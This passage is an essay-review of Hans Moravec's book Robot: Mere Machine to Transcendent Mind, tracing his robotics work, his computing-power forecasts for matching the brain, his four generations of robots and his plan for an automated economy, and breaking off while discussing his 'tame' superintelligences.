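# Hans Moravec's Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind (1999)

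## The author, the book and its predecessor Mind Children

*Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* is a popular science book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Oxford University Press released it in November 1998, though it is dated 1999. Moravec argues that robots will match human intelligence in less than fifty years and that people can arrange to live comfortably in an economy the machines run without them. He thinks the machines' descendants will leave Earth and eventually turn much of the universe into thought. He calls such machines "mind children", meaning that they descend from humanity through culture instead of genes. He is less alarmed than most people by the possibility that they will displace humans.

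*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec's synopsis, describes the book's seven chapters. In chapter 1 he starts from the tribal village, to which he thinks human instincts are still suited, and suggests that automation could let people return to something like it. Chapter 2 reviews the state of robotics. In chapters 3 and 4 he argues that intelligent machines are close, first from the growth of computing power and then through four generations of robots. Chapter 5 covers "tame" superintelligences, which are bound to support people through a long retirement. In chapter 6, "wild" superintelligences without that constraint spread into space and give way to ever purer computation. Chapter 7 ends with a "Mind Fire" crossing the universe, in which physical law matters less than interpretation. Moravec calls his tools for looking that far ahead "totally inadequate".

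### The Stanford Cart

Moravec, born in Austria in 1948 and raised in Canada, built robots from elementary school on. One of them, a turtle that steered toward light, won first prize at a Montreal science fair, according to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He went to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971 specifically to work on the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table with a television camera and a radio link to a computer in the building. Stanford engineers had built it for NASA in the early 1960s to study how an operator on Earth might steer a lunar rover. By the time Moravec arrived, several students had tried it and moved on. He got it running and drove it for fun from his office chair, until one day he drove it off a ramp. It took him nine months to get a working video transmitter again.

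His doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), describes a program that drove the Cart by sight alone. The program picked out distinctive points in a picture, looked for the same points in another picture taken from a slightly different position, and used the shift to calculate how far away each one was. It then planned a path around anything that stuck up from the ground. At first Moravec took the pictures as the Cart rolled forward, and the calculation was wrong 10 to 20 percent of the time. He noticed that the small lizards he kept in a terrarium swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. Moravec recounts that this led him to mount the camera on a slide that moved it sideways in exact steps, and that the extra views solved the problem.

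The Cart then moved about a metre every ten to fifteen minutes. It completed several 20-metre indoor courses, each in about five hours. Outdoors it went around two obstacles and hit a third. In *Three Degrees for a Mobile Robot* (1984), Moravec wrote that the surprising difficulty of this work had convinced him that anyone building a machine that moves about by itself faces the key problems of perception and intelligence.

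### The disagreement with McCarthy

Since the early 1970s, years before the Cart made those runs, Moravec had been asking how much computing power vision requires. According to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the laboratory's main computer was far too slow to do even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, then the standard computer for artificial intelligence research. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and the eye handles about ten images a second, so he treated vision as ten pictures a second, each of a million points. The visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges, so he estimated that it performs a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second. The PDP-10 needed 160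 seconds for one such operation, a shortfall of 1.6 million times. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. A separate calculation, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second, gave a shortfall of roughly a million times for the whole brain.

John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder and Moravec's adviser, did not accept the conclusion. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. He thought existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough, and could "perhaps" reach human-level vision too. He also argued from Moravec's own numbers, which implied that a PDP-10 could completely process a picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under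 two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if power was all that was missing, Moravec should be able to demonstrate a machine that saw properly but very slowly.

This is a good objection, and the best reply to it is in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an article Moravec (1978) wrote for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. It explains how slow computers held back his research. The Cart's program took minutes to process each picture, and a change to the program often showed its effect only after tens of pictures. Many promising ideas would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower, so that a trial took days or weeks, and he could not reasonably try them. More computing power would therefore help researchers find the right programs as well as run them. McCarthy partly agreed, granting that the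 shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in power. The two were closer in 1976 than Moravec's 2004 account suggests. There he remembers the orthodoxy as holding that the computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for a few more Newtons and Einsteins.

### Why seeing is harder than reasoning

Programs on those same machines played respectable chess and did algebra better than most people who knew the subject, which gave some support to the belief that computers were already big enough. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec grants that this belief can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing". His first reason is the quantity of data. He recalls in the book's preface, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), that each picture from the Cart's camera was a mosaic of a million points. The computer took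 seconds just to touch every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more than this every tenth of a second.

The other reason is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for a very long time, and the ones that did it badly left few descendants. In a passage from the 1988 book, quoted in Leithauser's *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), Moravec writes that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world. Reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and works because the older machinery supports it. He puts abstract thought at perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see so well that it feels effortless, while their clumsiness at arithmetic makes arithmetic look like the greater achievement. Computers have no such inheritance, so arithmetic is easy for them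 and seeing is hard. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox, though Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, also pioneers of the field, made it in the 1980s as well.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful, and argues in the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it. Researchers take an interest in tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, or the reverse. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, like predicting share prices. Leaving out those two groups makes human and machine difficulty look inversely related, whether or not they are across all tasks. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, and speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that anyone could build without the evolutionarily older abilities that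 support it.

The complaint about selection seems right, and it is a reason not to use the paradox to guess which task machines will master next. It does less damage to Moravec's argument to McCarthy, which was about computing power. One of Narayanan's examples even supports that argument. Object recognition improved abruptly in about 2012, when researchers ran ideas largely dating from the 1980s on graphics processors fast enough for them. (McCarthy could reply that the ideas of 1976 would not have been enough.) Movement has improved more slowly. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably" when asked whether a leading humanoid robot could manage any stairs or doorway.

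### A forecast in several versions

Moravec has attached dates to his argument since the 1970s. In the *Analog* article he noted that the price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected a boom in cheap processors to make the next five years' fall a hundredfold. A small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 then cost about $1,000, and a million of them, wired together, should equal a brain. They would cost a billion dollars at 1978 prices, but only about a million ten years later, after a thousandfold fall. If software kept pace, he expected thinking machines to begin to appear by about 1988 and to cost as little as a pocket calculator fifteen years after that. In the 1998 preface he recalls this, with some embarrassment, as an implausible call for someone to spend billions on possibly one humanlike machine.

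Nobody did, and updates of the article projected human competence in multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years. But the computers that AI researchers used were getting cheaper without getting faster. Mainframes gave way to minicomputers, then to workstations and personal computers, and laboratory machines stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) until around 1990. Moravec uses MIPS to measure computers and, by analogy, nervous systems, and in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) he equates 1 MIPS with the brainpower of an insect.

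For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec redid the estimate for computers an individual could afford. He predicted that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he again predicted forty years, but for $1,000 computers.

Moravec's forecast was still forty years away in *Robot*, but the predicted price had fallen to a tenth. He explains in the preface that a slight rise in the estimated difficulty had been partly offset by faster growth in computer power. The rise was more than slight, since his figure for the brain had gone from 10 trillion to 100 trillion instructions a second. The new date is roughly consistent with these changes. Ten times the power at a tenth of the price means a hundred times more computing for each dollar. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, had put the improvement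 at a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a hundredfold takes about thirteen years. The implied date slipped by ten, from 2028 to 2038. There is reason to be suspicious of a forecast that stays forty years away for a decade, although Moravec did change its terms and readers can check the change. He thought his schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

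### Mind Children and the robot surgeon

The scene that most readers remember from *Mind Children* is an operation that transfers a person's mind from the brain to a computer or robot. People now call this uploading, though Moravec also writes of downloading and of transmigration. In the version in *After Life*, the patient lies awake with the skull open while a robot surgeon rests a hand packed with microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates that layer of tissue. While the patient holds down a button, the program's signals replace those of the real tissue, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and goes on to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. The abandoned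 body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

After that the mind can run a thousand times faster, copy itself, travel as a laser message and trade memories with others until "individual" no longer means much. Moravec makes the surgery slow to persuade the reader. The patient never loses consciousness or their train of thought, so it is hard to name a moment when the person could have been lost. But the button tests less than it seems to, because if the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, the patient will report no difference, whatever has happened to the experience. Moravec assumes that the experience is transferred too.

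In a long and mostly admiring review for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser found the same assumption elsewhere in the book. Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" as labels for two kinds of message inside a robot, then drops the quotation marks and writes as if the robot felt them. Leithauser thought Moravec was probably right to treat the mind as a kind of machine but unwise to pass over the controversy. He also wondered whether a being that cannot die would still be human.

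Harvard University Press asked McCarthy to report on the manuscript of *Mind Children*. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) told the editor to publish it. He wanted Moravec to be franker about the wishful thinking in some of the hardware chapters. He now found the extrapolations of computer power, which the two had argued about ten years earlier, "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

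Newspaper and trade reviewers found Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) entertaining. In *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better* (*The Washington Post*, 1988), Perrin guessed that it was "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press", but he also warned readers against dismissing it. Kirkus Reviews (1988) found "a lot of sci-fi fun and games" in it and considered its author highly knowledgeable. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, an opponent of the idea that machines can think, reviewed it in *Matter Over Mind* (*The New York Review of Books*, 1990). Carnegie Mellon's entry for the book lists translations into six languages. Moravec later wrote that it had received many nice reviews and a few angry ones that used words like "horrific" and "immoral".

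### From Bantam to Oxford

A successor to *Mind Children* was in draft by the early 1990s. Blair, who read it under the title *The Age of Mind*, told his readers to expect it from Bantam Books early in 1994, but it did not appear. Tom Easton, the book columnist of *Analog*, later received the manuscript as *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots* and reviewed it, but had to shelve the review when Bantam cancelled the book. Easton (1997) gives no reason for the cancellation in *Moravec's Mind Age*. He was circulating the unused review by e-mail because he had heard that another publisher was about to publish the book.

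Oxford did so the following year, and Easton (1999) finally printed the review in *The Reference Library*, much of it word for word, under the new title. A good part of *Robot* must therefore have been written some years before it was published. Moravec did rearrange it, however. The last chapter of the manuscript Easton read answered the standard objections to machine intelligence, on the model of Alan Turing's 1950 paper, whereas the published book ends with the Mind Fire.

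Easton called the book to some extent "a recapitulation and updating" of *Mind Children*. Its two central ideas, machine descendants and uploading, both appear in the earlier *Analog* article, which refers to the "progeny of our minds" and describes an operation in which a surgeon replaces the brain in clumps of about a hundred neurons. The dated generations of robots are mainly a tidier version of an earlier forecast. *After Life* had already predicted general-purpose robots by about 2000, machines that could rehearse their actions in imagination by about 2020, and humanlike reasoning by 2030. *Robot* assigns each of four generations a decade and a comparable animal. It also adds a plan for supporting people once their labour has lost its value, and a much longer discussion of metaphysics at the end.

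Moravec admits one big failure among his near-term predictions of 1988: there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. Several small companies had been selling security, cleaning and transport robots that followed prearranged paths by sensing walls and special markers. He had hoped these would lead to machines that perceived their surroundings and roamed freely, but customers did not want the early robots and the companies fizzled. "But, this time for sure!" he writes in the preface, and sets new dates: factory vehicles that find their way through unmapped areas by about 2000, small robot vacuum cleaners for the home by 2005, and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010.

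## From computing power to humanlike robots

Moravec's forecast rests on a calculation about the retina. Neuroscientists understand the retina fairly well, and robot programs can do some of the same work, so he used it to estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of nerve tissue. *Rise of the Robots*, an article he published in December 1999, gives the fullest version of the calculation. A layer of the retina a tenth of a millimetre thick detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Ten million detections a second, at 100 instructions each, come to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

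He then scaled up by weight. The processing layer weighs about 0.02 gram and the brain 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much, so the brain should be equivalent to 75 million MIPS. He rounded this to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. The book's third chapter and a companion paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), reach the same total by taking the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina. These factors are rough, but a factor of two hardly matters here. A disc with Moravec's dimensions would weigh closer to 0.03 gram, which lowers the multiplier to about 50,000.

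The choice of what to scale by matters much more, and it explains why Moravec's figure for the brain rose tenfold between his two books. In *Mind Children* he had scaled by the number of neurons. For *Robot* he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, preferred neuron counts when he commented on the companion paper in 1998. By his count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but a lower multiplier makes it too large. Sandberg also tried counting the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec rejected counting signals altogether, answering that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing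 it". He defended volume as a better guide than neuron counts because evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one large one.

For memory, Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept roughly this ratio throughout their history, and he took the match as support for both estimates. The support is weak, because buyers of personal computers settled on the ratio for reasons that need not apply to brains. A machine with much less memory could run only small programs, and one with much more felt slow.

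### The growth of computing power

To estimate when a 100-million-MIPS computer would arrive, Moravec plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900, using 150 machines from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 1997. The amount doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. In response to some engineers who expected miniaturisation to stop soon, he pointed out that others had made the same prediction in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about thirty times larger than in 1996, and that progress had then sped up.

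Moravec explains why robots had improved so little while computers improved so fast by pointing to the "long stall", the decades that laboratory computers spent at about 1 MIPS. Research budgets shrank as fast as computer prices fell. By his account, AI researchers worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 machines by the late 1980s. Once budgets could fall no further, computing power rose, to 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States with a 25-MIPS laptop doing more than 95 percent of the driving.

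Chess was an exception to the stall because computer companies had lent their best machines for it. Moravec used it to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. In that case, the two players had about equal computing power for chess, which would support his estimate.

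The check is close to circular. Nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and if the brain had Sandberg's 10 billion MIPS, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would seem just as plausible. Such efficiencies can vary enormously, by Moravec's own numbers. He rates people at less than a millionth of a MIPS when they follow arbitrary instructions, as in long arithmetic, which is less than one part in a hundred trillion of the power he estimates for the brain.

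The predicted date depends heavily on how quickly computing power doubles. The best desktop computers of 1999 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, so they had to become 100,000 times faster to reach the 100 million MIPS estimated for the brain, which takes about 17 doublings. They would get there in 2016 if speed doubled every year, in about 2025 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years. The date is less sensitive to the estimate for the brain. If the true figure is ten times higher, computers would reach it three to seven years later.

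Moravec's dates vary within this range. The companion paper predicts that cheap machines will have the hardware in the 2020s. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of *Robot* for SIAM News, the mathematician James Case (2000) read the book's chart as giving a date of about 2020, while in 2004 Moravec remembered the date as about 2030. In the 1999 article he allows 30 or 40 years for a typical personal computer to become a million times faster "at the present pace", though twenty yearly doublings would be enough. Another version, *Robots Among Us*, gives 20 or 30 years. He seems to have been allowing time for a slowdown, or for the software, without saying so.

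### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected useful robots long before computers reached human power, and he expected sales of each generation to pay for the next. The book describes four generations of universal robots, about ten years apart, from roughly 2010 to 2040. His preview of the chapter on these robots gives no MIPS figures for them, but he published some before and after it, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), the 1999 article and a 2003 article for Communications of the ACM.

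| Generation | 1993 | 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (lizard) | 1,000 MIPS, 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS, by 2010 | 10,000 MIPS, by 2020 |
| Second (mouse) | 30,000 MIPS, 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | 300,000 MIPS, within about 30 years |
| Third (monkey) | 1 million MIPS, 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | 10 million MIPS, within about 40 years |
| Fourth (human) | 3 million MIPS, 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS, by 2040 | 300 million MIPS, within 50 years |

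The 1999 figures are closest to those in the book, which also puts human performance at 100 million MIPS. The 1993 figure for the human stage is even lower than the same essay's figure of 10 million MIPS for a brain.

A first-generation robot would be about the size of a person and able to find its way around, climb stairs and handle everyday objects. Its owner would load programs for particular chores, as on a personal computer. These programs would be fixed, and Moravec thought such a machine would have "the personality of a washing machine". If the robot could not finish a step in a kitchen because the worktop was too cramped, its owner would have to give up on the job, rearrange the kitchen or get new software.

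The second generation would learn from its own successes and failures. Small programs called "conditioning modules" would run alongside the chore programs. They would send a positive signal when, for example, the robot works quickly or keeps its battery charged, and a negative one when it breaks something. Each step in a chore would come with alternatives, such as gripping a handle from above or from below, and the robot would come to prefer those that earned positive signals. This is a form of reinforcement learning. In the cramped kitchen, the robot would make several false starts and then probably find its own way to do the chore. However, it would learn slowly and have to make all its mistakes with real objects.

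A third-generation robot would carry a simulation of its surroundings, built from learned models of how things look and how they behave when someone pushes, lifts or drops them. By running the simulation slightly faster than real time, the robot could see that an action was about to go wrong and stop. It could also practise a new task many times before trying it, making most of its mistakes in the simulation, and copy a task it had watched someone else do. The simulation would include people too. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot might consult its model of its owner and answer that the owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. Moravec calls this "a kind of consciousness".

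The fourth generation would add a program that reasons about the simulation. Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s, planned its movements by proving theorems about the blocks around it, but it could handle only a few blocks. Moravec thought the third generation's simulator would supply the tidy, labelled description of a real place that such programs lacked. If told that the water is running in the bathtub, the robot would add the flow to its simulation, see the tub overflow and go to turn off the tap. The simulator would also save the reasoning program from wasted work. Moravec's model for this is a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1959. Before trying to prove that two triangles were congruent, the program drew an example with random measurements and gave up if the triangles did not match.

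Moravec defends the schedule by comparing it with evolution. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he compares the memory of large computers with the number of neurons in the largest brains, and finds that computers grew about as much each decade as brains had every hundred million years. Brains got from small fish to people in a few hundred million years, so robots should need a few decades. He admits that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary, though changing the match would leave the relative speed the same. The larger difficulty is that engineers may not work out how to use more memory as quickly as they can buy it.

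### Hardware and software

Bonnie Holte Bennett objected in *AI Magazine* that faster hardware does not supply the software and that estimates of the brain's power keep rising. The second point is fair, since Moravec's own figure grew a hundredfold between the early 1970s and *Robot*, and in 2003 he tripled it again for a humanlike robot. His estimates for animals rose too. In 1999 he thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with the mental power of a guppy, would guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar places. *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an updated version of the article in Scientific American, puts the requirement at 10,000 MIPS and equates that figure with a guppy's mental power.

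In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that if, as Moravec claimed, progress depends on the power of a typical researcher's computer, a government could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that. Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the other 1 percent would have gained only about seven years, and that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, progress would still have been faster after the cut.

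A few days later Moravec replied with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers, each with a computer that doubles in power every year, reach human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten were fired and the savings spent on computers for the rest, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This answer is sensible, but it is a large concession, because if the number of people trying things also matters, we cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive from computer prices alone. Hanson noted that the model still did not specify how many trials success would take.

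Hanson also objected to Moravec's examples. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting had improved with faster computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computing power. These researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knows, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect those to improve at the same rate. Moravec answered that human intuition is mostly unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He did not explain how computers would acquire the knowledge, beyond saying that a commercial robot industry would pay for gathering it.

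Machine learning has since partly answered Hanson's objection to Moravec. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Faster hardware can therefore supply software, given enough data. Training takes far more hardware than Moravec's chart allows for, because the chart covers only the computer that runs the finished mind. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture. Moravec did expect factories to train programs on big computers and copy the results into robots, and he guessed that the big computers might be 1,000 times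 as powerful as the robots' own.

### The forecast against the record

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 basic arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's figure, if an instruction is roughly equal to an operation. Carlsmith gives little weight to Moravec's retina method. The retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that imitate it more closely seem to need at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, though Carlsmith suspects these networks are inefficient.

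Later estimates still disagree. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 with a hundredfold spread, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range from about 10^17 to several times 10^18. Estimates for copying a particular brain in detail go much higher. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* quotes a range from 10^15 to 10^30, but Moravec asked only how much computing power is needed to do the same jobs as a brain. His figure for that now looks too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. Under his method, correcting it would delay his forecast by about three to thirteen years.

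Moravec expected 100 trillion instructions a second to be available for $1,000 between about 2020 and 2030, and the hardware arrived roughly on time. By 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do up to 10^14 (100 trillion) FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games that went on sale in 2025 at $1,999, does about the same in ordinary single-precision arithmetic. However, these chips reach such speeds only on work that splits into many similar calculations, while Moravec's chart was about general-purpose computers. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on the companion paper, had suggested that specialised chips might reach these speeds first. Moravec granted that such chips sometimes help but thought the advantage "may be fleeting".

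Moravec's robots arrived later than he predicted. *Robot* includes drawings of the "Dustbot", a home vacuum cleaner that would map rooms in three dimensions with small cameras, clean under the furniture, and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself. Moravec (1998) gives it a 1,000-MIPS computer in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, and in the preface he expects such machines by 2005. The first Roomba went on sale in 2002, but it moved at random and could get trapped in clutter. Its maker, iRobot, did not sell one that both mapped the home and emptied itself into a dock until 2018.

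Moravec's prediction that the factory vehicles would arrive by about 2000 was less far off, and he helped to build them. In February 2003 he and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid, a Pittsburgh company, to sell carts that navigate without wires or markers. They hoped to have a product in about a year. By late 2007 Seegrid had sold its first dozen robots, which pulled loads around warehouses and factories. Someone walks the robot along a route once while four pairs of cameras record the surroundings in a three-dimensional grid. On later trips the robot compares new images with the grid, and it can tolerate poor light and objects that have moved. It did this with about 5,000 MIPS, the computing power Moravec had once assigned to a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

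Reliability probably explains much of the delay. Moravec knew from experience that customers would send back a robot that got lost or fell down the stairs after a month of perfect work, and that it had to run for about six months without a mistake before they would forgive one. The last few percent of reliability can take a long time to achieve, as it did with self-driving cars. The Carnegie Mellon van did more than 95 percent of its own driving in 1995, but Waymo did not offer the public in Phoenix rides with nobody at the wheel until 2020. The universal robot has not yet reached that level of reliability. Moravec's 1993 specification for the first generation included being safe and reliable on stairs, which Jonathan Hurst would not promise for a leading humanoid in 2026. By the book's timetable, the second generation should be well established by now and the third a few years away.

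Programs that reason have meanwhile advanced far beyond machines that move. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for years one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. This is broadly the order of events Moravec predicted. The book puts humanlike reasoning last, in about 2040, but that forecast was about robots. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected the conventional AI industry to perfect reasoning separately while robots slowly acquired perception and movement, and he thought the industry's programs "should be quite superhuman" after 40 years. He also told IT World Canada that vacuuming a rug is much harder for a computer than proving theorems.

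Moravec was less accurate about how AI would develop. He expected programs to understand language deeply only when they could connect words to a robot's simulation of the physical world. In 2003 he still thought that the symbols in a reasoning program were "meaningless unless interpreted by humans", and gave the example of a medical program that needs a doctor to enter the symptoms. Language models instead learned from huge amounts of text, without a robot to connect words to the world, and became useful in almost every kind of office work. Moravec also expected robotics to outgrow the information industry and drive the rest of AI, but so far roboticists have more often borrowed methods and models from language and image research than supplied them. Several of the mechanisms he described did work. Robots now commonly learn by reinforcement, by imitation and by practising in simulation, though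 engineers usually run the simulation on large computers before the robot leaves the laboratory.

The most serious evidence against the book comes from a test that Moravec proposed himself. He wrote in 1999 that if computing power is what robots lack, they should match one animal after another as their computers improve. If it is not, some skills will elude them even when they have power to spare. He estimated that a robot with a lizard's mind, able to do almost any simple chore, would need 5,000 MIPS. Ordinary desktop computers passed 10,000 MIPS in 2008, so the hardware has been cheap for about eighteen years, yet nobody sells such a robot. Moravec could reply that he underestimated the lizard, and the modern work on the retina gives that some support, but a good graphics card would have enough power even if a lizard's mind took a hundred times more than he thought.

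## From the automated economy to the Mind Fire

Moravec's case for a fully automated economy starts from a mismatch between human instincts and modern life. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, he argues that people had over a million years to adapt to villages and stone axes, but far too little time to adapt to Manhattan and microchips. In Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for *Wired*, he compared workers in modern cities to "animals who have been forced to learn circus tricks". Schooling can already take up half a working lifetime. Moravec thinks further progress could end the strain, because nobody has to keep up with machines once they do all the work.

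According to Case, the book puts the Stone Age villager's working day at two to four hours. Anthropologists dispute such low figures, which usually leave out the time people spend preparing food and making tools. But the plan only requires that people can live contentedly without jobs, and Moravec gives modern examples of this. The citizens of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates live on oil money while foreign workers do the work that robots would do elsewhere. Switzerland combines generous welfare with Italian immigrant labour. These examples don't quite fit, since by his own description most Swiss citizens work and many Gulf citizens hold undemanding government jobs. They support the more plausible claim that people enjoy light work and security.

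### A pension from birth

*The Age of Robots*, the 1993 essay that shares its title with chapter 5, explains why shorter hours would not be enough. After the industrial revolution, Moravec writes, political reforms gradually halved working hours, which spread the work among more people. Robots that could do nearly everything would push the working day toward zero. People might still make a living by serving and amusing one another while robots ran farming and manufacturing, but they would have to buy food and goods from the robot industries, and robots would buy nothing frivolous from them. Money would pile up in the industries. At what he calls "the ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essentials that nobody could afford.

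Shareholders would prevent this extreme, because they would keep collecting and spending dividends. Most other people would then live like tradesmen around a feudal court, selling services to a small class of hereditary owners. Moravec expects the majority to vote for a different system, so the owners would lose their position after the workers had lost theirs.

James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec preferred to extend Social Security, the American state pension. He expected it to need a subsidy from general taxes anyway, as the number of workers per pensioner fell. Taxes on robot companies could pay for the subsidy, and as automation spread, the government could keep lowering the retirement age until people retired at birth. He wanted to call the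 money a pension because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

Case agreed with Moravec about where automation was heading but disagreed about how it would get there. Moravec pictures employment as a triangle, with a broad base of low-skilled jobs and a small elite at the top. Robots enter at the base and push people upward until they leave through the tip. Case objected that computers and machine tools were instead removing the middle, the work of managers and skilled production workers, and leaving jobs that were either too complex for a machine or not worth building a machine to do. Case expected people to leave through both the top and the bottom of the triangle as machines improved.

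Economists later documented the same hollowing-out in the United States and Europe and named it job polarisation. Moravec should have expected it, because the paradox named after him implies that bookkeepers will lose their jobs before cleaners do. His 1993 essay does mention computers replacing clerks, secretaries and managers. Blair records his plan to retire displaced workers "in progressively descending age brackets", but under that plan a bookkeeper who loses a job at 35 would have to wait decades for the retirement age to come down. Moravec's remark that governments could distribute the money under other names suggests a better scheme that pays people whatever their age.

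Another difficulty is that companies can move. Moravec expected poor countries to catch up by offering robot industries land and raw materials at lower tax rates, since these industries would no longer need trained workers. Case thought poor countries would instead lose their one advantage, cheap labour, and factories would move back near their customers. Even if Moravec was right, countries that cut taxes to compete would also be cutting the pensions those taxes fund. He thought communities that taxed too heavily would "learn modesty of expectation", and he told Blair that international rules would have to prevent the worst. His plan therefore depends on a good deal of cooperation between governments, which he says little about.

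### Keeping the machines tame

By this stage the companies run themselves. The law already lets corporations own property and make contracts, and Moravec sees no need to let them vote. He thinks people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can build robots that enjoy serving. This is in tension with chapter 4, where, as Case reports, he wants to welcome some of these machines "into the land of the living".

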